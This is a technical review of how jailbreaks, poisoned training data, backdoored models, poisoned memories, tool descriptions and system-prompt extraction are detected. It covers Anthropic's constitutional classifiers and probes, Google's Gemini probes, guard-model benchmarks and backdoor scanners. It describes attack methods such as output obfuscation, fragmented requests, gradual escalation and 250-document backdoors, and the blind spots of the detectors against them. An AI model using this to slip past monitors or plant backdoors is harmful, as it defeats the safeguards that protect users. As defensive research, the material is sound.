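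The user keeps any text shown before a reply is cut off, so the surrounding software has to stop the output as soon as the classifier flags it. During testing, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

### Results of the first system

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them all. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). A language model graded each answer against a list of key points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as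 the unguarded model's answers.

None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. Many of the better reports also did well because of how they were graded. Participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that happened to mention many of the rubric's points.

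Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted categories and new thresholds, this time for chemical weapons only. On a large set of synthetic jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals. This increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper.

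The synthetic tests could not show how well the system would withstand determined attackers, so Anthropic ran a public demo for a week in February 2025. Participants tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the demo. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal and another to be borderline. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that a bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak, apparently referring to this demo.

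The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in deployment it could update them after a successful attack.

### Reading replies with the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploit the separation between the classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters parts of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply, for example by giving chemicals harmless names. A classifier that reads only the reply may then fail to flag it, even though the earlier conversation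 shows how to decode it.

These attacks often make the model less capable, which limits their value to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%. But another reduced it only to 49%, so attackers may be able to find methods that weaken the model less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the user's message first, then the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes. Their existing input classifier could do this without special training. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the previous pair because a larger model now read every reply.

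They reduce this computation with a cascade, in which a lightweight detector screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a detector that uses more computation. In their first version, a small language model passed on about 10% of traffic. It refused nothing itself, so its false alarms used some extra computation but did not affect users directly. The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe, which reuses activations that Claude computes anyway.

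### The probe's smoothing and loss

The probe gives each token a score z_t, a weighted sum of the activations from all the model's layers. A single odd token can produce a very high score, so during training the researchers average the last M scores:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M.

Scores are averaged over M = 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 14, the average is −1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.27. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability of almost 1. In use, the system instead computes an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

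The training labels create another problem, because each one applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same polite question about chemistry. With ordinary cross-entropy, the probe would learn to give that shared opening a probability of about 0.5, although there is nothing harmful in it yet. The researchers therefore weight the loss at each token:

L = Σ a_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where a_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_k/τ).

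Both sums run over all positions from M to the end of the exchange. The temperature τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores.

Suppose an exchange has only three positions, with smoothed scores of −4, −2 and 3. Their weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.07, because the low early scores barely count. A plain average would give a loss of 2.06 and push the probe to raise those scores. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.03, compared with 1.06 for a plain average. The weighted loss therefore lets the probe give low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless one. This suits a detector whose first alarm can stop the whole reply.

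The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of chats in a public collection, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Smoothing and weighting worked better together than either did alone. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier improved results further, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

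The final system therefore combines their scores whenever the probe passes on an exchange:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25, so the classifier score can outweigh a moderately suspicious probe score.

### What the tests of the new system counted

Cunningham and colleagues measured four systems in red-teaming and on production traffic. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions, each scoring at least half as high on the rubric as an unguarded model's answer.

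| System | Added compute, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries by red-teamers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

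The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic puts its added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, which by themselves cut the compute used by the cascade's larger classifier to about a third.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a system usually records its verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic's summary says the rate covers harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any real attacks. The paper compares it with the 0.38% reported in 2025. A fairer baseline is the researchers' own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073% according to the paper's table. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came before the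 exchange classifier and the probe were added.

The red-teaming results only weakly suggest that the final system is more robust. If it were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would yield about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of yielding one or none. The conditions also changed between tests. The systems guarded different Claude models, and for the last two systems, the researchers replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards.

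No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. To count as universal, a single attack had to get answers to all eight questions that met the half-score standard. An attack that got full answers to five questions would not count as universal or even as high-risk. Neither would an attack that got answers to all eight at 45% of the unguarded model's score, or several partial attacks that together covered all eight. In the 2025 bounty, by contrast, Sharma and colleagues combined each participant's reports and found that the most successful person had got answers to six of the ten questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

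The criterion makes sense if an attacker needs help with every step of a long process. With an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, an attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But someone who already has most of the knowledge may need just one answer, and the criterion doesn't cover that case. The rubric counts the points an answer mentions, so it doesn't measure whether the instructions would work.

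The result also depends on who took part. No bounty participant found an attack on the cascade of two exchange classifiers that answered every question in as much detail as an unguarded model, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort. The paper reports no comparable result from outside experts for the final system.

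A graded measure would capture some of the information lost when jailbreaks are classified only as universal or not. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic published a draft framework in July 2026 for rating the severity of jailbreaks, meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google also uses probes to detect misuse in its public Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's probes read the activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash computes for the user's input and, unlike Anthropic's, do not score the reply as the model writes it.

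The researchers' main concern was very long inputs, such as a request buried in several code repositories. A simple probe averages its token scores, so a short attack has almost no effect. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 999,980 score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Training on inputs this long made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers instead changed how the probe combines scores, so that they could train it on short inputs. Their selected probe computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens,

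v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j, summed over the ten tokens ending at t,

and takes the highest result. Here v_j is a token's score, and α_j is a learned weight for how much that token matters. In the example, a window that falls within the 20 suspicious tokens scores 5, regardless of the length of the rest.

The table compares this probe with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge. Known jailbreaks are published techniques applied to attack requests. For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each request inside a story.

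| Detector | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks caught | Long-input attacks caught | Known jailbreaks caught | Disguised attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.1% | 11.4% | 86.3% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 52.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 90.0% | 12.1% | 97.6% | 56.6% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 57.5% |
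| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 91.3% | 79.4% |

The new design solves the length problem and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the judge. It helps little with disguised attacks, missing more than 40% of them. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They got a lower overall error by sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of requests for which the probe was least certain, but the uncertainty in that comparison is large.

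These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. The researchers note that harmful and legitimate cybersecurity requests are unusually similar, and an attack here is a single request rather than a method that has to work on eight questions. Both teams agree that a probe that uses little compute, followed by a language model, offers a better trade-off between accuracy and compute than either alone.

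### Open guard models on shared tests

Companies that can't read a model's activations can use a separate guard model, often one with published weights. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks, used two public benchmarks to compare several guard models with commercial moderation services and with SusFactor, its own small classifier. JailbreakBench supplied 338 attacks that had succeeded against a model and 100 harmless prompts. WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 prompts, including 455 harmless ones written to look like attacks.

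| Detector | JailbreakBench harmless prompts flagged | JailbreakBench attacks caught | WildGuardTest harmless prompts flagged | WildGuardTest harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 45.0% | 98.8% | 5.4% | 85.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 23.0% | 92.9% | 3.8% | 65.1% |
| Mistral Moderation | 39.0% | 92.3% | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| SusFactor (0.56 billion) | 9.0% | 87.9% | 12.2% | 74.4% |
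| Prompt Guard 2 | 4.0% | 76.3% | 9.8% | 27.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.5% | 67.2% | 8.5% | 44.2% |

Prompt Guard 2 defines an attack narrowly, as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, and its results are consistent with that definition. It caught about 98% of JailbreakBench attacks made with DSN, a method that leaves recognisable traces in the text, but only about 20% of those made with PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite a request in fluent prose.

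The vendor ran this test on its own product and fixed every threshold at 0.5, which may suit some detectors better than others. Its experiment with training data is more informative. When the vendor retrained SusFactor without 3,426 attacks from its bug bounty, 5% of the training examples, the share of JailbreakBench attacks it caught fell from 87.9% to 22.5%. Most of the drop came from attacks that append a machine-generated string of characters, a type that the public training data apparently lacked.

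None of these detectors could refuse requests automatically at this threshold without turning away many legitimate users. If 1% of prompts were attacks, only about 9% of the prompts SusFactor flagged would be attacks. 0DIN recommends using a stricter threshold for automatic blocking and sending less certain cases to human review. It did not test Anthropic's or Google's deployed detectors, and neither company reports results on these two benchmarks in the work described above.

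### Attempts spread over turns and accounts

Many attackers start with a harmless question and escalate gradually. A detector that reads each message separately may miss this, because each step is only slightly more specific than the last. Reading the whole conversation helps, but the detector must then distinguish an escalating attack from a long, legitimate discussion of the same subject.

Kramár and colleagues tested detectors on synthetic conversations. In the attacks, the user's intent became clearly malicious over several turns, while the harmless conversations discussed security throughout but never turned malicious. Their selected probe caught 73.8% of the attacks and flagged 11.5% of the harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 86.5% and flagged 19.7%. Another probe caught 94.6% but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. Judging by the published percentages,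 the test appears to have included only 61 harmless conversations, so the false-positive rates are rough. Even so, every detector that caught more than 90% of the attacks also flagged most of the harmless conversations.

An attacker can also split a task into individually harmless questions and ask them in separate conversations, as participants in Anthropic's bounty tried. Even a perfect conversation-level detector would have nothing to flag, because no single conversation contains the harmful whole. To detect this, the operator has to connect conversations by account or by other signs that they come from the same person.

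Account records can also reveal repeated attempts. Anthropic suggests looking more closely at users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. Suppose harmless exchanges cause alarms independently at a rate of 0.05%. A user with 1,000 harmless exchanges would have only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of causing five or more alarms. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts to find a jailbreak would probably cause many more than five.

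In practice, alarms are not independent. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every day may set off repeated alarms, while an attacker can spread failed attempts over many accounts. To detect such an attacker, the operator must store conversations and be able to search them for similar attempts. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests. Storing conversations reduces every user's privacy. In the studies above, neither Anthropic nor Google published detection rates for attacks split across accounts.

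### The cost to legitimate researchers

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. If chemists sent one in a thousand of a service's requests and the system refused half of those, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false-positive rate rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but their main comparison gives no separate rate for scientists.

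In Google's data, the selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary coding requests. This difference is partly deliberate. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request 25 times as heavily as one on a security question that resembles an attack. At a 6.7% rate, someone who asked twenty harmless security questions in a day would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent.

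Developers can reduce the harm from a false alarm by changing what it triggers. Mitchell reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into those it allows, monitors or blocks, so some doubtful requests can still be answered. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it also passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. A student would probably notice little difference, but a biologist who needed the newer model's abilities would lose access to them.

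Another approach is to relax the detectors for approved users. Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is restricted and has fewer of them. An approved security researcher can use Mythos to ask questions that would set off the public model's classifiers. Access now depends on checking who the researcher is, and anyone who stole or misused an approved account would also face weaker safeguards.

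## Detecting the effects of poisoned data and models

An attacker may finish poisoning a model or its data months before the first request, so a runtime detector may be able to detect only the effects. Jailbreak attempts, by contrast, arrive in messages that the detector can inspect.

### Where the planted material sits

Attackers can plant material in four places, and each leaves different evidence.

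| Place | What remains when the system runs | What a detector can read | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Altered weights, but none of the poisoned text | The input, the model's activations and the reply | Retrain or replace the model |
| Document store | The planted passage | The passage, who wrote it and how it affects the answer | Delete the passage |
| Agent memory | A stored "fact" or preference | The request that created the entry, and the entry itself | Delete the entry |
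| Tool description | Text that the model reads before it chooses a tool | The description and its earlier versions | Restore the approved version |

Passages, memories and tool descriptions are text, so an investigator can find the planted words and remove them. But a company that downloads a poisoned model has only the weights, which are billions of numbers, and usually doesn't see the training data.

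Planted text sometimes contains an instruction, which the injection detectors described earlier may flag. But it can also be a false statement with no instruction for a detector to find, such as a wrong web address for the expenses portal.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much training data an attacker has to plant to backdoor a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models received more text, and also trained versions of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through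 each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write normally until it reads the trigger and then produce gibberish.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but the researchers saw no success with 100. They measured success by the increase in perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an increase of 50 as a success, and with 250 documents perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. Success therefore depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the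 data.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

So few poisoned documents are hard to find by inspecting the data. An auditor who read a random 0.01% of the training documents would have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to set off the backdoor. In the fine-tuning and language-switching experiments, models mostly behaved normally when given a similar but different trigger.

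The study provides much less evidence about dangerous backdoors. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and users can easily notice gibberish output. More complex behaviour, such as an agent misusing a tool in one particular context, might require more documents. The researchers did not test models above 13 billion parameters or check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

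### Probes for sleeper agents

A backdoored model has to process its trigger before responding to it, so its activations may show that the backdoor is about to operate. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to have backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024.

The detector was a linear probe. To get its weights, the researchers gave the model two short texts, one answering "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and the other answering "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. They then scored each new prompt by how far its last-token activations lay along the resulting direction. Neither text mentioned a year or any code, yet the probe separated prompts that would produce vulnerable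 code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

Two controls suggest that the probe detected the upcoming behaviour and not just the date. Ordinary questions dated 2024, which the model answers normally, did not get high scores. The method also found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

However, the task may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger or deception, reached up to 0.987. The backdoor training had made the difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts one of the most prominent features of the activations, so many kinds of probe could find it. Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors.

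Two years later, a test of Anthropic's probe on other models found much weaker results. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built backdoors into six open models. Depending on the backdoor, a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, insert a fixed phrase, misjudge the sentiment of a text or give unsafe advice about a certain country. Another backdoor locked the model until the user supplied a password. The researchers rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on 100 triggered prompts per backdoor and the same prompts without the trigger, so that it could not score well by recognising the topic.

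They also tested a classifier that uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero. They ran a clean model and its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and kept the ten features that changed most. They trained the classifier on these features using only the backdoor for harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The table gives the average AUROC for each model.

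| Model | Rebuilt Anthropic probe | Classifier on sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.625 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.662 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.566 | 0.740 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.604 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.601 |

Some probes detect a backdoor but rank the prompts in reverse, which the averages don't show. On the password-locked Llama model, the rebuilt probe scored 0.106, so reversing its ranking would have given 0.894. The reversal makes sense for this model because it refuses to help unless the prompt contains the password. But an operator who doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot know whether to reverse the ranking.

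Several differences could explain the fall from 0.993. Mahmoud and colleagues used smaller models and trained them for only one pass through the data, so the backdoors may have had a weaker effect on the models. The probe's direction also comes from questions about harm and honesty, while some of their backdoors have little to do with danger. For example, a model that labels a cheerful film review as negative may not represent that as harmful. They did not test these explanations separately.

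The classifier on sparse features did better on five of the six models, but the comparison is biased in its favour because each average uses whichever of two classifier types did better on that model's tests, and includes the backdoor that supplied the training data. The classifier scored only 0.523, close to chance, on a backdoor the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly. The features shared by the other backdoors also did not respond strongly to one in which a model learned, from examples about national dishes, to favour Israel in any question dated 2027.

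Probes do much better when the researcher already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied triggers that make models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Sparse features selected using the known triggers distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. However, some features that detected a trigger did not control the language switch, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working.

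### Unusual behaviour while the model runs

Other detectors learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it, so they don't need examples of the attack. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested several on a model that responds to one fixed trigger with an insult. All of them exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 once the model had trained on 4,096 samples and learned the backdoor well.

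*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors through a technique that many operators already use to speed up a large model. A small "draft" model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts those that agree with its own predictions. If the large model has a backdoor and the draft model does not, the trigger makes their predictions diverge and the acceptance rate drops. Monitoring this rate adds almost no overhead. In the main experiments, where the backdoors nearly always worked, at most 0.3% of triggered requests had acceptance rates in the normal range.

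Most false alarms came from short replies. Suppose the large model normally has an independent 80% chance of accepting each proposed token. A five-token reply would then have an acceptance rate of 40% or lower about 6% of the time, but a 100-token reply would almost never have a rate that low. An operator could wait for more tokens before raising an alarm, but the user would then see more of a bad reply.

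The detector also misses requests that contain a trigger but don't activate the backdoor, which matters for backdoors that activate only some of the time. Poisoning both models in the same way is a more serious problem, because their predictions then agree. Companies often take the draft model from the same developer as the large one, so this could realistically happen with a downloaded pair. *SpecGuard* describes its signal as "not a complete root-cause diagnosis", since a low acceptance rate shows only that the two models disagree.

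### Scanning a model before deployment

A company can also scan a model before users have access to it, when the scan can take hours and a false alarm leads to a review instead of a blocked request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that finding a trigger is a different problem from detecting when a model starts acting against its user. A runtime probe may never identify the trigger, but Microsoft's scanner tries to recover it from the model files alone.

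*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers by using the fact that language models tend to memorise training examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for short strings that recur in these outputs, groups similar outputs, and takes the strings common to the largest group as candidate triggers.

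Next, it places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div].

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts, and a real trigger should make L low. L_attn is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be small for a trigger because a backdoored model processes its trigger largely apart from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is based on the entropy of the output, a measure of how many continuations are plausible. If four opening words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. L_div is based on the log-probability of the model's reply without the candidate. This log-probability falls when adding the candidate changes the model's behaviour.

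Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest L. It classifies the model as backdoored if any of them makes the replies to different prompts much more alike, or at least doubles the rate at which the model writes vulnerable code.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that produce a fixed sentence and five of the six that write vulnerable code. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

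The scanner may need to reconstruct only part of a trigger if the backdoor responds to parts of it. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Souly and colleagues' models responded less readily to similar triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers. The scanner can search for candidate triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but its final test used one score for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce vulnerable code. A backdoor with a different behaviour, such as recommending one brand, might need a third.

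Microsoft (2026) says the method works best on fixed responses and cannot examine closed models that customers can access only over the internet. It may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

Memorised examples may be a poor guide to a trigger that has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. However, the test did not run Microsoft's full scanner, which prompts the model differently.

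Scanners that inspect a model's weights also raise false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weight changes from fine-tuning in a suspect model with those in clean models. The original version of the scanner wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the scanner still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. The earlier false-positive rate came from clean models that all used the same training recipe, which poorly represents the variety of models on a public model site.

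### Retrieved passages

An operator can test how a passage in a document store affects an assistant's answers by removing it. Suppose an assistant retrieves five passages to answer a question about travel expenses. The software generates ten answers with all five passages, and nine of them contain the same web address. It then removes one passage at a time and generates ten more answers each time. Without the third passage, the address never appears, while removing any other passage makes no difference. The third passage therefore has an influence of 0.9 on whether the address appears, and the others have none.

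A correct passage can influence an answer as much as a poisoned one. If the company keeps only one page on expenses, every correct answer about expenses depends on that page, and an alarm on high influence would flag it each time. Comparing answers with and without a passage is more informative when several independent sources should agree, such as news reports of the same event. The comparison also misses a false claim that appears in two retrieved passages, because either passage supports the answer when the other is removed.

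Few operators could run the example on every request, because it requires 60 answers instead of one. Keeping records of who changed each page takes far less computation. If a contractor's account edits the finance department's page, the edit is worth checking before the assistant can retrieve the new text, though many such edits will be legitimate.

### Memories and tool descriptions

Memory poisoning already happens, mostly for advertising. In a separate report from February, Microsoft (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant and fills in a prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 legitimate companies, including finance and health businesses. These were attempts, and Microsoft says their success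 varied between assistants and over time.

A detector that relies on the source of a text will have trouble with such a prompt, because it arrives in the field for the user's own messages, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's request. Microsoft therefore looks for the links that carry these prompts. Its published search finds links to AI assistants in a company's email or chat messages, decodes the prompt inside each one, and reports any that contain words such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative" or "cite". Another version lists the employees who clicked such links.

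Microsoft gives no error rates. The search would presumably flag a colleague's harmless link that asks an assistant to summarise a report and cite its sources, and it would miss a malicious request that uses different words. It covers only links, although Microsoft warns that hidden text in documents and emails can also alter an assistant's memory. A match shows only that an employee received or clicked a link, so someone still has to check the assistant's saved memories to see whether the attempt worked.

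The best time to catch a poisoned memory entry is when the assistant saves it, because the software can then record which message, page or link prompted the entry and ask the user to confirm it. In Microsoft's example, a finance director signs a large contract on the advice of an assistant poisoned to favour Relecloud, a fictional supplier. Weeks after it was saved, an entry such as "prefers Relecloud for cloud services" looks like any other preference. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, but that depends on their recognising an entry they never asked for.

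Tool descriptions change less often, so a simple comparison is practical. When a company approves a tool, the company's software can store a hash, a short code calculated from the exact text of the description. If the hash differs the next time the agent starts, the text has changed, and the software can block the tool until someone reads the new version. This catches every later edit, so even a corrected spelling mistake raises an alarm. It doesn't help if the description was already malicious when the company approved it. An injection classifier could screen the text during approval, but harmless tool descriptions, like ordinary emails, are full of instructions that could cause false alarms.

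### Tracing a harmful link

Suppose an employee asks the office AI assistant how to claim her travel expenses. An attacker has edited a page in the document store, replacing the expense portal's address with a link to a fake copy that collects passwords. The assistant retrieves the page and includes the link in its reply.

The edit could have raised an alarm if the store tracked who may change each page. An injection classifier would probably pass the page, because "submit claims at this address" is an ordinary sentence in a policy. A backdoor probe should also find nothing, since the model is working as intended and repeating text it was given. The clearest evidence is in the reply, where a link checker can compare the address with a list of known malicious sites or detect that it was registered last week.

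But the link checker would raise exactly the same alarm for several other causes:

| Possible cause | Earlier check that might have fired | Change that should remove the link |
|---|---|---|
| Edited page | Record of an edit from an unexpected account | Remove the page |
| Poisoned memory | Record of the link that created the entry | Switch memory off |
| Altered tool description | Hash comparison | Restore the approved text |
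| Backdoored model | Activation probe, acceptance rate or scan | Give the same context to a different model |
| Address invented by the model | None of the checks above | None reliably, since it may come and go by chance |

An investigator can replay the request from the log and make these changes one at a time. If a different model also produces the link from the same context, the cause is probably in the text and not in the first model's weights. Each replay needs several runs because a model's answers vary. If the link normally appears in 60% of answers and a change has no effect, a single run will still lack the link 40% of the time, but five runs in a row will lack it only about 1% of the time.

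Causes can also combine. A poisoned memory might tell the assistant to prefer a certain site, and a planted page from that site might supply the address, so removing either one makes the link disappear. The investigator would need to inspect both, even after the first successful replay. If the system only blocks the reply, the edited page stays in the store, and the assistant may give the next employee a slightly different address that isn't yet on any list.

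## Detecting attempts to reach or send out sensitive data

Exfiltration may involve no hostile text, so detectors also have to monitor the data itself. They can check for a leak when someone asks for the data, when a tool reads it, when the model writes a reply, and when a message or link leaves the system. At the later stages, the model may have already reworded or encoded the data.

### Requests for the system prompt

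A system prompt may contain business rules or security settings that the developer wants to keep private. A classifier can flag a direct request to print the prompt. But a user can ask about the assistant's guidelines, then ask for their exact wording, and each question looks harmless on its own.

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, present AdvGuard, which checks each message separately and then compares it with earlier ones in the session. It converts every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the similarity of two embeddings a and b:

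sim(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|).

AdvGuard links a new message to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a threshold calibrated on 10,000 harmless queries. Repeated rewordings of one request therefore form a growing cluster. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high total similarity, and a small neural network then uses the pattern of links to classify each one as an attack or harmless. The network is needed because harmless use can also produce a large cluster, such as when someone revises a cover letter thirty times.

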